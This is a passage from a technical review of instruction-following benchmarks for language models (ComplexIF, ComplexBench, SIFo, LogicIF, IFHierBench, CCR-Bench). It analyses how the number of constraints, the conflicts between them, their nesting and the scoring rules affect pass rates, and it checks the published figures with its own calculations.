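The constraint-level rate barely changes with the count, averaging 33.4% for one constraint, 40.1% for two and 37.6% for three. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra constraints don't make each one harder to satisfy, and that prompts with more constraints fail more often because there are more chances to miss one. This seems to contradict the falling rates that Harada and colleagues and Vasileva found. Three constraints may be too few for the effect to show, or the filter may obscure it. The filter keeps a three-constraint task only if a strong model meets all three constraints in the same answer, so it removes hard constraints from long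 lists more often than from short ones. This would also explain why all 14 models had a higher constraint-level rate with two constraints than with one, which would be odd if the constraints were equally hard.

On the rubric split, models met 90.6% of the items on average but passed only 53.0% to 76.5% of the tasks, depending on the model. On average, they passed 75.7% of the tasks that had at most three items but only 28.3% of the longest ones, which had 15 to 20, although there were just 24 of these. Conversation length made no detectable difference on the verifiable split.

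### What reasoning changes

Letting a model reason before it answers raises these scores more than making it larger does. On ComplexIF's verifiable split, switching on thinking raised Qwen3.5 27B's score from 22.3% to 37.6% and the 9-billion-parameter version's from 16.0% to 28.0%. Without thinking, increasing the size from 4 billion to 27 billion parameters added only about 7 points. GPT-OSS 120B's score rose from 12.7% at low reasoning effort to 23.1% at high. Thinking also lengthened the Qwen answers from about 700 tokens (word fragments) to between 5,300 and 6,100.

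Xu and colleagues ran the commercial models with thinking on and all the open ones except GPT-OSS with it off, so the main ranking is not a fair comparison between commercial and open models. With thinking on, Qwen3.5 27B scores higher than Claude Opus 4.6 (31.5%) and slightly higher than Gemini 3.5 Flash (36.2%).

ManyIFEval suggests that reasoning helps by making a model slightly more reliable on each constraint. With ten constraints per prompt, o3-mini met 94% of individual constraints at low reasoning effort and 98% at high effort. From these rates, the independence model predicts that o3-mini would meet all ten constraints on 54% and 82% of prompts, and the actual rates were 53% and 78%. The small gain on each constraint was therefore enough to explain the large gain on whole prompts.

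Telling a model to plan may not have the same effect. Vasileva asked three models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude 4.7 Opus, to write a plan before answering, and compared the results with a control of equal length. Planning did not change how performance declined as constraints were added. Having the models check and revise their own answers raised the prompt-level rate by 11.5 points for DeepSeek V4 Pro and 3.7 for GPT-5.5, but did not improve Claude's.

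### Why whole prompts pass more often than the product predicts

All 14 models in ComplexIF do better on whole prompts than they would if they met or failed each constraint independently. Xu and colleagues put the average difference at 3 points for two constraints and 6 points for three. This could mean that meeting one constraint helps with another, but differences between tasks can produce the same result even if it doesn't.

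Suppose half the tasks are easy, so that a model meets each constraint with probability 0.8, and half are hard, with probability 0.2. Within each task, the constraints are independent. The overall constraint-level rate is 0.5, so the independence model predicts that $0.5^2$, or 25%, of the prompts with two constraints will pass. In fact 64% of the easy ones and 4% of the hard ones pass, which makes 34% overall. If $p$ is the probability that applies in a given task, the general rule is

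$$\text{average of } p^2 = (\text{average of } p)^2 + \text{variance of } p$$

The excess for two constraints thus equals the variance in difficulty between tasks. An excess of 3 points corresponds to a standard deviation of about 17 points, which is plausible for ComplexIF. Of the 1,168 tasks that Xu and colleagues analysed for this purpose, 36% were solved by none of the models and 4% by all of them. Xu and colleagues too attribute the excess to shared task difficulty.

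The filter probably adds to it. If a strong model has a 30% chance of satisfying a whole list in one attempt, it has a 94% chance of succeeding at least once in eight attempts, which keeps the list in the benchmark. With a 5% chance per attempt, the list stays in only 34% of the time. The filter is therefore more likely to remove lists whose constraints interfere with each other. ComplexIF measures how models handle combinations that are known to be achievable, so it can't show how often constraints clash in unfiltered requests.

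An experiment with retries also points to differences between prompts. Vasileva gave three models five attempts at each prompt and counted the prompt as passed if any attempt met every constraint. If the attempts had been independent, the pass rate would have risen by as much as 51 to 54 points. The largest observed rise was 22 to 24 points, presumably because a model that fails a prompt once tends to fail it again.

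Averaging over models has a similar effect. In Vasileva's data, the 15 models together met 40.7% of the individual constraints in lists of eight and satisfied 5.7% of the lists in full. If each constraint were met independently at that rate, less than 0.1% of the lists would be satisfied in full. Much of the difference arises because a few strong models pass a fair share of the prompts while weak ones pass almost none, not because meeting one constraint makes the others much easier to meet.

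### Conflicts between pairs

In August 2026, Anand and Chattaraj (2026), in *Instruction Stacking Collapse*, looked for interference directly. They used 22 constraints that a program can check, such as valid JSON, at most 50 words, exactly five bullet points, or a section headed "Assumptions". For each of the 231 possible pairs, they calculated

$$\text{interaction} = P(A \text{ and } B) - P(A)\,P(B)$$

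where $P(A)$ and $P(B)$ are the pass rates of the two constraints when each appears alone. A negative value means that the pair fails more often than the separate results predict.

Fifteen pairs of constraints are logically impossible to satisfy together, such as at most 50 words and at least 150 words, or JSON and a Markdown heading. Of the other 216, Anand and Chattaraj report that about 12% are in conflict, meaning that the interaction is more negative than chance would explain. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.6 always produced exactly five bullet points and always included the "Assumptions" section when each was the only constraint. It never did both together, although an answer could satisfy both by putting some of the five bullets in that section.

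The 12% figure needs some caution because it falls outside its reported 95% confidence interval of 4.6% to 11.6%, although it matches the 26 conflicts the paper counts for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Either the figure or the interval is wrong, or they describe different quantities. Of the other models, Gemini 2.5 Flash had 34 conflicts and GPT-5-mini had 23.

Constraints also helped one another about as often as they clashed. For Claude Sonnet 4.6, 42 pairs of constraints had a significant positive interaction, and many of these pairs included a requirement to name sources. Anand and Chattaraj suggest that a required section gives the model a natural place to name them. Interactions were only weakly similar between models, with correlations of 0.23 to 0.28, so a conflict found in one model may not exist in another.

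### Contradictions in long random lists

Anand and Chattaraj also combined the constraints at random into lists of up to 20. The constraint-level pass rate was about 96% with one constraint. With 20, it fell to 60% for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 43% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 20% for GPT-5-mini. They deliberately kept impossible combinations because real prompts can also contain contradictions. But a list of 20 leaves out only two of the 22 constraints, and leaving out any two still leaves at least one of the fifteen impossible pairs, so no list of 20 can be fully satisfied.

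Some pairs of constraints are impossible to meet together, so at least two constraints must fail in any list of 20. In more than half of the possible lists at least four must fail, so a perfect model would score no more than 80% on those. An answer in valid JSON can meet at most 12 of the 20, because JSON rules out nine other constraints in the pool and the two word limits exclude each other. Failing the JSON constraint loses one point, but meeting it may lose nine, so part of the gap between the models may reflect which constraints they fail when two conflict.

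Contradictions don't explain everything, since GPT-5-mini's 20% is far below any of these limits. Its performance also fell the most steeply of the three models, even though it had the fewest conflicting pairs. Anand and Chattaraj attribute that fall to accumulation, which is hard to reconcile with their claim elsewhere that pairwise conflicts drive the collapse.

They then had Claude Sonnet 4.6 rewrite each list, grouping related constraints and noting which should take priority in a conflict. On lists of 8 to 20 constraints, this raised GPT-5-mini's rate by 11 points and Gemini 2.5 Flash's by 3, but made no reliable difference to Claude Sonnet 4.6. Padding or reordering the list helped GPT-5-mini very little, so the rewriting itself seems to matter. Weaker models apparently benefit from having a list's structure spelled out, which fits Vasileva's finding that planning did not help strong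 models.

### Why studies disagree about interference

Vasileva concludes that failures are nearly independent and that interference between pairs does not cause the collapse, whereas Anand and Chattaraj find dozens of conflicts. They disagree partly because Vasileva removed incompatible combinations from the list in advance, and partly because they measured different things.

Vasileva's correlation shows whether two constraints fail in the same answers, given how often each fails in a list. Suppose a model always keeps the JSON format and, as a result, always breaks the limit on title length. Because the title limit fails every time, there is no variation to correlate. Anand and Chattaraj's formula would give this pair the worst possible score, because both constraints pass when they appear alone. A low correlation therefore rules out clustered failures, but not one constraint consistently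 causing another to fail.

Even a complete table of constraint pairs would miss some conflicts. A user might ask for at most 100 words, exactly five paragraphs, and at least 30 words in each paragraph. Any two of these constraints are compatible, but all three are impossible to satisfy at once. *Boosting Instruction Following at Scale* (2025) raises the same possibility for what it calls soft conflicts, where an answer can satisfy all the constraints but models struggle to produce one. After removing outright contradictions, the researchers measured how hard each remaining pair was to follow together and concluded that soft conflicts partly explain why compliance falls as lists grow.

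When constraints contradict each other, models tend to keep some over others. Vasileva gave them 444 impossible prompts, including some that banned the letter "e" but required the word "telephone". The models often included the word and never avoided the letter. In *ConInstruct* (2025), adding a conflicting constraint made models less likely to satisfy the earlier one, and they tended to follow the later one.

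### Order within the list

A constraint's position in a prompt may affect whether a model follows it, even when no constraints contradict each other. Purpura and colleagues built the MOSAIC benchmark from prompts for marketing emails, product reviews and similar texts, each with 1 to 20 constraints from a pool of 21. They tested seven models, all from 2025 or earlier. The Llama, Qwen3 and DeepSeek models were more likely to follow constraints near the start of the list, while Mixtral, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet were more likely to follow those near the end. Nearly all the models did worse when the list had more than 15 constraints.

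These position effects are hard to separate from the effect of length. Later positions exist only in longer lists, where compliance is lower anyway, so a model unaffected by order would still appear to follow early constraints more often. Because length lowers compliance at late positions, the finding that Mixtral, Gemini and Claude follow late constraints more often is harder to dismiss. Vasileva shuffled the order at every length and found almost no relation between position and success.

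MOSAIC also shows that conflicts depend on the model. In at least four of the seven models, answers that hit a target for easy reading were less likely to contain the required keywords (correlations of about -0.28 to -0.34). For other pairs of constraints, the correlation was positive in some models and negative in others. For example, one constraint requires a special marker at the start of the content, and another requires the answer to be in JSON. Success on the two was positively correlated in Claude 3.7 Sonnet (0.63) but negatively correlated in Qwen3 8B (-0.53). The marker can go inside the JSON or in front of it, where it breaks the format, so the difference may come from how each model interprets the request.

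### Interference with the task itself

A constraint can also make the task harder. *On the Paradoxical Interference between Instruction-Following and Task Solving* (2026) reports that models solved fewer problems after researchers added constraints to the prompt. Making the prompt longer without adding constraints had almost no effect, so length was not the cause. According to Anand and Chattaraj, models solved fewer problems even when a correct solution already satisfied the added constraints. Kutomanov cites an experiment by Mittal in which a constraint on the form of the answer cut one model's accuracy on arithmetic word problems from 93% to 27%.

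Adding constraints doesn't always harm the underlying task. In StyleMBPP, the share of programs that passed their functional tests stayed fairly stable as Harada and colleagues added style rules, even though compliance with those rules fell sharply. This is visible because the benchmark tests both function and style. ComplexIF's verifiable split, like IFEval, checks only the constraints, so it would miss any damage to the task.

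## Order, conditions and nesting: how constraints depend on one another

In many requests, one part determines whether, when or where another part applies, whereas in a flat list every constraint applies to the whole answer from the start. A shop's instructions to its chatbot might call for an apology only if the parcel arrived damaged, a translation of a summary that the chatbot has to write first, or a 60-character limit on the headline alone.

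Papers use "nested" in two senses. The first is logical, such as a condition inside another condition. The second concerns the layout of the answer, such as a rule for one bullet point in a subsection of a report. A constraint's scope is the part of the answer it applies to, and the scope's nesting depth is the number of levels between that part and the whole answer.

A request can have nested conditions or nested output without having both. "If the patient is under 12, give the dose by weight; otherwise, if she is pregnant, refer her to a doctor; otherwise, give the standard dose" has one condition inside another, but the answer may be a single sentence. An order form in JSON with a postcode inside an address inside a customer record has three levels of nesting but no conditions.

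### Four ways to join constraints

ComplexBench (Wen et al., 2024) covers logical dependencies between constraints. The table lists its four ways of combining constraints, with examples from the paper.

| Type | What the answer has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| And | Meet all the constraints at once | Summarise the news in bullet points, within 100 words |
| Chain | Complete several tasks in order | Introduce the *Mona Lisa*: first the year, then the background, finally the impact |
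| Selection | Work out which condition holds and follow that branch | Describe a painting in English if it contains an animal, otherwise in Chinese |
| Nested | Do one of these inside another | Decide whether a customer's comment is positive; if it is negative, find the reason, then follow one of two further instructions depending on that reason |

Apart from the flat lists, which use only And, 240 prompts contain a Chain, 350 contain a Selection and 85 contain both. The dependencies vary in strength. In the *Mona Lisa* example, only the order connects the steps, because a model could get the year wrong and still describe the painting's impact correctly.

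A model can choose the right branch of a selection prompt by luck. In the two-branch prompts that annotators first wrote, the first branch was correct about 70% of the time, which would have rewarded a model for always choosing it. Wen and colleagues therefore wrote more versions with different conditions, until each position was correct equally often. For example, two versions differ only in their subject, which is the *Mona Lisa* in one and a painting of a galloping horse in the other.

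These versions also allow a stricter test, in which a model must answer every version of a prompt perfectly. On prompts with nested conditions, the November 2023 release of GPT-4 passed this test for only 14.9% of the groups of prompt versions.

### Scoring an answer when one step depends on another

For each prompt, Wen and colleagues wrote yes-or-no questions about the constraints and about how they are joined, such as whether the answer follows the right branch. Some questions have prerequisites. In a Chain, every question about a task depends on all the questions about the task before it. In a Selection, every question about a branch depends on the model having chosen that branch correctly. If $r_q$ is 1 when the answer to question $q$ is yes and 0 when it is no, the final verdict is

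$$r'_q = r_q \times \prod_{p \,\in\, \text{Dep}(q)} r_p$$

where $\text{Dep}(q)$ is the set of questions on which $q$ depends. One failed prerequisite turns the product into 0. The benchmark's score is the share of questions with a final verdict of 1, so it is a constraint-level pass rate with penalties for broken dependencies.

In one ComplexBench prompt, the model must first give an example of how people in different professions use continuous learning to advance their careers, in at most 200 words and ending with "End of example." It must then write an article of about 500 words that refutes the example, with clear points and strong emotion. Seven questions cover these requirements, three about the example and four about the article.

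Suppose the example is 230 words long and everything else is right. A plain average scores the answer six out of seven, or 86%. Under ComplexBench's rule, the four questions about the article fail along with the word limit, so the score is two out of seven, or 29%.

The plain average seems fairer here, since an example that is 30 words too long doesn't spoil the article that refutes it. But if the first task had been to add up a household's bills and the second to write a budget from the total, a wrong total would make the budget useless, and 29% would be more accurate. ComplexBench can't distinguish these cases because its rule links whole tasks, not the specific constraints the next step depends on.

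Wen and colleagues checked the rule against human judgement. People compared 500 pairs of answers and, for each pair, chose the better one or called a tie. The benchmark's scores matched their verdicts on 61.4% of the pairs with the rule and 57.4% without it. The difference is 20 pairs, so the evidence for the rule is modest.

Ren, He and colleagues (2026), in *LSRIF*, proposed a milder rule and used it as a reward in training. Each failed step multiplies the credit for later steps by a factor $\lambda$, which they set to 0.5, and only the branch whose condition holds counts towards the score. For the answer above, the example earns two-thirds, and the article earns full marks, which the rule then halves:

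$$\frac{\tfrac{2}{3} + 0.5 \times 1}{2} \approx 58\%$$

The same answer can thus score 86%, 58% or 29%, depending on how much a later step should suffer for an earlier mistake.

The discount helped in training. When Ren and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with no penalty for earlier failures ($\lambda = 1$), the model fully satisfied 49% of CFBench prompts. With $\lambda = 0.5$ it satisfied 54%, while harsher and milder penalties gave 52% and 51%, respectively. These results show that the rule is a useful training signal for a small model, but it may not be the best measure of an answer.

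### Are chains and conditions harder to follow?

All 15 models that Wen and colleagues tested scored lower on structured prompts than on flat lists. GPT-4 scored 88.1% on flat lists (And), 76.6% on Chain, 76.5% on Selection and 67.5% on prompts with both Chain and Selection. Those models are now more than two years old, but *Incentivizing Reasoning for Advanced Instruction-Following of Large Language Models* reports a similar pattern for a newer model, DeepSeek-R1, which scored 92.4%, 83.2%, 82.3% and 80.1% in the same order.

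One objection is that the structured prompts also contain more constraints, and Kutomanov counts ComplexBench among the benchmarks that can't separate the number of constraints from the difficulty of the task. The data support this objection for Chain, since the And prompts average 4.14 constraints, compared with 4.94 for Chain prompts without further nesting and 6.32 for nested ones.

Extra constraints don't explain the lower scores on ComplexBench's Selection prompts. Those with a single level of conditions average only 2.06 constraints, yet every model scored lower on them than on And prompts. ComplexBench also reports a constraint-level score, so extra constraints lower it only if they make each one harder to meet. Selection prompts are much longer, though, averaging 753 characters compared with 279 for And, because they have to spell out every branch.

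The scoring rule is a more serious problem for the comparison. Prompts of the And type have no prerequisites, but in a Chain or a Selection, a model can lose several points for one mistake because other questions depend on it. Scores would therefore fall even if models found each question as easy as in a flat list.

A rough calculation shows how much. Suppose a model gets each question right with probability $p$, its score on And prompts. A typical single-level Chain has about five questions, say two on the first task and three on the second. The first two pass at rate $p$, but each of the others also needs both of the first two to pass, so it passes at rate $p^3$. The expected score is

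$$\frac{2p + 3p^3}{5}$$

A typical single-level Selection has about three questions, one on the choice of branch and two that depend on it, so its predicted score is $(p + 2p^2)/3$. The table compares these predictions with the actual scores, in percent.

| Model | And | Chain, predicted | Chain, actual | Selection, predicted | Selection, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 88.1 | 76.3 | 78.7 | 81.1 | 81.5 |
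| Claude 3 Opus | 88.6 | 77.2 | 78.4 | 81.9 | 76.4 |
| Llama 3 70B | 85.8 | 72.2 | 76.9 | 77.7 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 84.5 | 70.0 | 68.6 | 75.8 | 66.1 |
| Qwen1.5 7B | 80.2 | 63.0 | 59.8 | 69.6 | 51.9 |

For Chains, the scoring rule explains almost all of the gap, and three of the five models did better than predicted. For Selection, it explains the gap for GPT-4 but not for the weaker models. Qwen1.5 7B scored 18 points below the prediction, so the conditions themselves caused it trouble. Wen and colleagues suspect that models both choose the wrong branch and pick up instructions from branches they should ignore.

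The calculation assumes that failures are independent and that every prompt has the typical number of questions, so differences of a few points mean little. A plain average reported next to the dependent score would have made the calculation unnecessary.

Splitting a structured prompt into steps can make a model follow it less well. When Wen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5 Turbo one step per turn, its overall score fell from 68.2% to 65.2%, and the loss was largest on the most deeply nested prompts. They suggest that mistakes built up from turn to turn.

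The effect of depth on logical prompts also seems to depend on training. Ren and colleagues tested a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained on DeepSeek-R1's answers. On ComplexBench's prompts with both Chain and Selection, it scored 64.1% at a depth of two and 54.7% at a depth of three. After further training on sequences and conditions, it scored 68.7% and 69.1%, so the gap disappeared. Wen and colleagues list only 55 prompts in the deeper group, so the exact size of the gain is uncertain.

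Small models have since caught up with the 2023 version of GPT-4 on the benchmark as a whole. *ImpRIF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports 81.4% for Qwen3-8B, compared with GPT-4's 80.0%. Ren and colleagues report 78.5% for the same Qwen model, but settings differ between papers. None of these scores is for a flagship model of late 2026.

### Sequences in which each step needs the last

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *The SIFo Benchmark*, designed tasks with much tighter links than the *Mona Lisa* example. They had tested three small models on 20 requests, each with a flat list of six constraints arranged in all 720 possible orders. How well the models followed a constraint depended on its position, and the best position varied by model and by type of constraint. In a true sequence, the order is part of the task, so a benchmark can't favour one model by happening to list the steps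 in an order that suits it.

SIFo has 800 prompts of two to six steps each, divided equally into four groups. In the first, the model inserts, replaces and deletes words in a short passage, with each edit applied to the result of the previous one. The second alternates questions about a passage with changes to the facts in it. The third consists of school maths problems split into steps. In the fourth, a user's commands take effect only if the user has the right password or permission, and an earlier command may have changed the password.

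GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did best in most groups. The table gives the share of prompts whose final step was correct, in percent.

| Model | Editing text | Questions and changes | Maths | Security rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 42.5 | 37.5 | 91.5 | 77.0 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 34.0 | 43.5 | 92.5 | 82.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 18.0 | 39.0 | 87.0 | 72.5 |
| Qwen2 72B | 6.0 | 25.0 | 89.5 | 39.0 |

Accuracy fell at every further step, which Chen and colleagues say is expected because an early mistake carries over. GPT-4's 77% on security rules, for example, is what a model would score if it got each of four steps right 94% of the time. The fall therefore doesn't show that later steps are harder. The differences between columns show that the kind of step mattered far more than the fact that the steps formed a chain. Sequences of similar length were easy for Qwen2 72B in maths but nearly impossible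 in text editing.

Chen and colleagues count a whole prompt as correct if the last step is correct, on the assumption that a model can't get that step right without the earlier ones. Results from *LogicIF* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cast doubt on this. Zhang, Liu and colleagues took 426 solutions to programming-contest problems and had a language model turn the code into plain-language instructions, which average 662 words and are full of loops and conditions. The model under test has to carry them out without writing code, then report the final result and a set of counters, such as how often it went through a loop. An instruction counts as followed only if both the result and the counters are right in every test case.

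Models often reached the correct result with the wrong counters. On the hardest third of the instructions, GPT-4.1 mini got all the results right in 71.2% of cases but all the counters right in only 49.6%. The gap was much smaller for GPT-5 (88.5% and 82.0%) and o3 (84.9% and 79.9%). Some of these models may have followed the steps and miscounted, but others probably followed different steps, which a check on the final result would miss.

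GPT-5 fully followed 85.0% of the instructions, compared with 82.4% for o3 and 69.7% for Claude 4 Sonnet. When Claude 4 Sonnet didn't reason before answering, it fully followed only 43.9%. GPT-4o, which doesn't reason first, fully followed 20.7%.

GPT-5's score fell from 90.9% on the easiest third to 74.1% on the hardest, but this says little about nesting. Zhang, Liu and colleagues rank the instructions by a formula applied to the original code:

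$$\text{difficulty} = 3D + 2F + C + 0.5L$$

Here $D$ is the greatest depth of nested loops and conditions, $F$ the number of function calls, $C$ the number of decision points and $L$ the number of lines. At the benchmark's average values, function calls contribute about 25 points, decision points 11 and nesting 9.5, so an instruction rated "hard" may just be long.

The requests in these tests state every step, but Yang and colleagues wrote constraints that leave some steps out. For example, a request could ask for one closing sentence for each country that borders Portugal, without stating that Spain is the only one. Yang and colleagues draw each constraint as a graph whose nodes are facts to recall, arithmetic to do or conditions to check, with arrows from each node to those that use its result.

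Qwen3-235B met 59.3% of these constraints and fully satisfied 21.4% of the prompts, although it scored 83.5% on ComplexBench. After training on similar data, Qwen3-32B met 80.8% of the constraints on Yang and colleagues' own test, up from 59.1%, but its ComplexBench score rose only from 82.0% to 85.2%. Part of the larger gain probably comes from practice with prompts generated by the same method as the test.

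### Constraints on parts of an answer

*IFHierBench*, from July 2026, deals with the second kind of nesting. One of its examples is a request for a financial report in Markdown with three main sections. The "Executive Summary" section must have two subsections, one of which, "Highlights", must be a single sentence that mentions "YoY" (year on year).

A checker that treats the constraints as a flat list would search the whole report for "YoY". If the model left out the Executive Summary but used "YoY" in a section on revenue, the checker would count the constraint as met, even though the user wanted the term in the summary.

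IFHierBench avoids this by building each prompt and its checker from the same tree of constraints. The process has four main steps:

1. A language model (GPT-5.4) takes a prompt from IFEval and removes its constraints. For example, a request to turn an article into a news brief of at most 80 words loses its word limit. The model also collects suitable keywords and decides which formats would be natural for a news brief.
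2. A program picks one of these formats for the whole answer and grows a tree from it. The answer might be a JSON object with the keys "headline" and "bullets", and "bullets" might be a list of three items.
3. The program attaches constraints to the parts. The headline has to include "report" and "policy" and have at most 60 characters, and each bullet may have at most 15 words. A table of incompatible pairs and a set of limits on length rule out impossible combinations.
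4. Templates turn the tree into sentences, and each constraint gets a short piece of code that tests it.

To score an answer, the checker works down the tree. It reads the answer as JSON, finds the value of "headline", and only then looks for the two keywords and counts the characters. If it can't find a part, that part and everything inside it fail.

ComplexBench can also limit a check to one region of the answer, so the paper's comparison with earlier work is not quite right in listing no other benchmark that does. When ComplexBench tests whether the example about continuous learning stays within 200 words, a language model first copies the example out of the answer, and a program then counts only those words. This method can find a part that has no heading or key, but the model may copy the wrong passage. Wen and colleagues report that the method agreed with human graders on 95.4% of such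 questions, compared with 82.0% for a language model alone. A parser doesn't copy the wrong passage, but it can't find anything in an answer whose format is even slightly off.

### What developers' prompts look like

IFHierBench examined prompts from applications on GitHub to find out whether real requests have this kind of structure. It started with 2,888 prompts from 1,525 projects, filtered them by project popularity and prompt length, and kept the 1,232 that put at least one explicit constraint on the output. GPT-5.4 then identified the required format of each.

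About half of the prompts (50.8%) accept free text. The other 606 require a specific format, most often labelled sections, JSON, a list or Markdown. Of these, 411 (67.8%) contain at least one constraint on a part of the answer. The deepest constraint is at depth 1 in 255 prompts, depth 2 in 131, and depth 3 or more in only 25.

These figures show that nested scope occurs in real prompts, not only in benchmarks, although even very simple nesting counts. Under the instructions for GPT-5.4, a prompt already has a nested constraint if it specifies JSON with the key "items" and requires "items" to be a list. The prompts also come from software developers, whose programs have to read the output, so they don't show what people ask for in a chat.

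Prompts with a nesting depth of 3 or more make up 2% of the survey but a quarter of the benchmark, which has 150 prompts at each depth from 0 to 3. If GPT-5.5 did as well at each depth on the 1,232 surveyed prompts as it did on the benchmark, it would fully satisfy about 73% of them, compared with its published overall score of 53.7%.

### Does depth cause the fall?

The table gives the prompt-level pass rates of the seven models on IFHierBench, in percent.

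| Model | Overall | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 53.7 | 86.7 | 49.3 | 43.3 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.8 | 78.7 | 42.0 | 28.0 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 33.2 | 74.7 | 38.0 | 14.0 | 6.0 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 19.8 | 63.3 | 10.0 | 2.0 | 4.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 15.5 | 52.0 | 5.3 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Qwen3.6 35B | 14.8 | 48.7 | 7.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 14.7 | 52.0 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 1.3 |

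The ranking doesn't compare the models on equal terms, because GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.6 ran with high reasoning effort, while Gemma and Qwen ran in a compressed 4-bit form on a single graphics card. Still, scores fall steeply for all seven models, which the paper attributes to depth. But several other things change along with depth, including the number of constraints.

The paper doesn't print this number for each depth, but its results allow an estimate. The overall constraint-level pass rate is an average of the rates at the four depths, weighted by how many constraints each depth has. For all seven models, the published rates fit if prompts at depths 0 to 3 have constraints in the ratio of about 1 : 2.3 : 4.4 : 5.3. For GPT-5.5, for instance,

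$$\frac{1 \times 95.2 + 2.3 \times 59.8 + 4.4 \times 59.7 + 5.3 \times 66.9}{13} \approx 65.4$$

and the published figure is 65.3. A prompt at depth 3 therefore has about five times as many constraints as one at depth 0.

If each constraint at depth 3 were as easy to meet as those at depth 0, and independent of the others, the pass rate at depth 3 would be the depth 0 rate raised to the power of 5.3. The table compares such predictions with the actual rates of the three strongest models.

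| Model | Depth 1, predicted | Depth 1, actual | Depth 2, predicted | Depth 2, actual | Depth 3, predicted | Depth 3, actual |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 72 | 49.3 | 53 | 43.3 | 47 | 35.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 58 | 42.0 | 35 | 28.0 | 28 | 22.7 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 51 | 38.0 | 28 | 14.0 | 21 | 6.0 |

For GPT-5.5, the number of constraints alone would account for about 40 of the 51 points lost between depth 0 and depth 3. The rest of the loss appears at the first level of nesting. After that, the gap between the result and the prediction from constraint count doesn't widen for GPT-5.5 or Claude. The share of individual constraints each model met supports this. GPT-5.5 met 95.2% at depth 0, then 59.8%, 59.7% and 66.9% at depths 1 to 3, but its rate should have kept falling if depth itself were the obstacle. Gemini 3 Flash's rate did keep falling, from 80.4% to 43.9%, 20.5% and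 7.9%.

Unlike at depth 0, the answer at depth 1 has to be in a structured format. The paper's example at depth 0 asks for a poem in lowercase, and its example at depth 1 asks for a rap in Markdown with a section called "Imagery" in capitals. A model may have trouble with the format, with applying a rule to only one section, or with both. To separate the two, a benchmark would need tasks that require a structured answer but apply every constraint to the whole answer.

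The checker's treatment of unreadable answers adds to the fall. The paper ranks all 35 types of constraint by how often the seven models met them. The hardest is an exact character count, at 53.5%, and the fifth hardest is a sentence count, at 81.4%, so models met the other 30 types even more often. Yet the seven models' average constraint-level rate is only about 40%. The ranking and the average can both be right only if the ranking leaves out constraints that the checker failed without testing because it couldn't find the part they applied to. Roughly half of all constraints must have failed this way.

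Some of those answers surely lacked a required section or key, but others may have been nearly perfect. The sample checker in the paper passes the answer directly to a JSON parser. If the released checkers do the same, an answer that opens with a line such as "Here is your brief" would fail every constraint in the prompt. IFEval's loose scoring is designed to allow for such lines, but IFHierBench reports only strict scores. Strict scoring is reasonable for developers' prompts, because a program that reads the model's output would also fail on the extra line, but it doesn't measure whether models understand nested rules.

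This also explains why Gemini 3 Flash's constraint-level rate (24.1%) is, unusually, lower than its prompt-level rate (33.2%). The prompts it failed were mostly the long ones, in which one unreadable part made many constraints fail.

The wording may contribute too. The templates produce sentences that few people would write, and the paper describes them as more uniform than natural prompts. Its example at depth 3 is a prompt for a riddle about the word "key", written as a JSON object. The object must contain the key "target_audience", whose value must contain the key "Sources", whose value must have exactly three different entries. The prompt then says that one of the positions "in the value of key 'Sources'" has specific requirements, namely position 2, and that item 2 must be in lowercase. The paper's list of constraints counts positions from zero, but another passage calls the first element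 "item 1", so it is unclear which entry the checker would test.

These constraints are nested, but they have nothing to do with the riddle. The program chose them as arbitrarily as IFEval's designers chose theirs. An answer would pass without containing a riddle if it had three made-up sources, with the right one in lowercase.

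## Tasks that tie content to format or run through a workflow

In much professional work, unlike in IFHierBench's riddle, the constraints and the content affect each other. A lawyer who has to fit an argument into two pages must choose which points to leave out, and that choice changes the argument. Constraints are entangled when meeting one changes what it takes to meet another or to do the task itself. Xue and colleagues list entanglement first among the features they say distinguish CCR-Bench from earlier benchmarks.

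### Three cases of entanglement

Suppose a user asks why a loaf of bread failed to rise and wants every step of the cause in at most 60 words. The word limit is a fragmented constraint, but meeting it affects the content of the answer. A writer who is 20 words over has to compress the explanation, and a careless cut leaves a gap in the reasoning. A ban on commas affects the content much less, since a writer can usually remove a comma without changing the explanation.

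In a restaurant's staff schedule, one fact can affect every entry. Suppose Ana, Ben and Carla each cover a different evening from Friday to Sunday. Ana is away on Friday, Ben is away on Sunday, and Carla is a trainee who can't work alone on Saturday, the busiest night. The restaurant also needs a Hindi speaker on Saturday. If only Ana speaks Hindi, the one valid schedule is Ben on Friday, Ana on Saturday and Carla on Sunday. If only Ben speaks it, the order has to be Carla, Ben, Ana, so all three move.

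A company might refund customers automatically if their balance is below a threshold, unless their fraud score is too high. Applying this rule takes only two look-ups, but the second can reverse the result of the first. A customer with a low balance and a high fraud score meets the first condition but should not get an automatic refund. If a model paid that refund anyway, a checker that scored the two conditions separately would give it half marks.

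### What CCR-Bench contains

CCR-Bench has 174 items in three parts. The first part contains requests that combine content and format. To build it, Xue and colleagues filtered public collections of user requests down to 80 difficult ones, then had Gemini 2.5 Pro add constraints that are common in practice and that models often fail, such as word limits. The constraints came from four groups: format and structure, logic and reasoning, content, and context of use. Experts edited the results and kept 64 requests with two to six constraints each.

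This recipe resembles the one Xue and colleagues criticise. Gemini's instructions were to take a finished request, choose suitable constraint types from a list, and add them with phrases like "must include". Gemini could match the constraints to the request, whereas IFEval draws them at random, but nothing in the procedure guarantees that the constraints affect each other.

The second part has 70 workflow tasks. The model gets a flow chart of a business process and a set of tools, and in most tasks it talks to a simulated customer. It has to follow the right branch and call the right tools. Some flow charts contain a sub-procedure that the model has to start without being told, before returning to where it left off. Others leave out a tool call that the model has to infer. Fifty-five tasks cover six settings, such as flight booking and printer support, and the other 15 are abstract exercises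 with long chains of tool calls, such as solving a maze. Scripts check the results.

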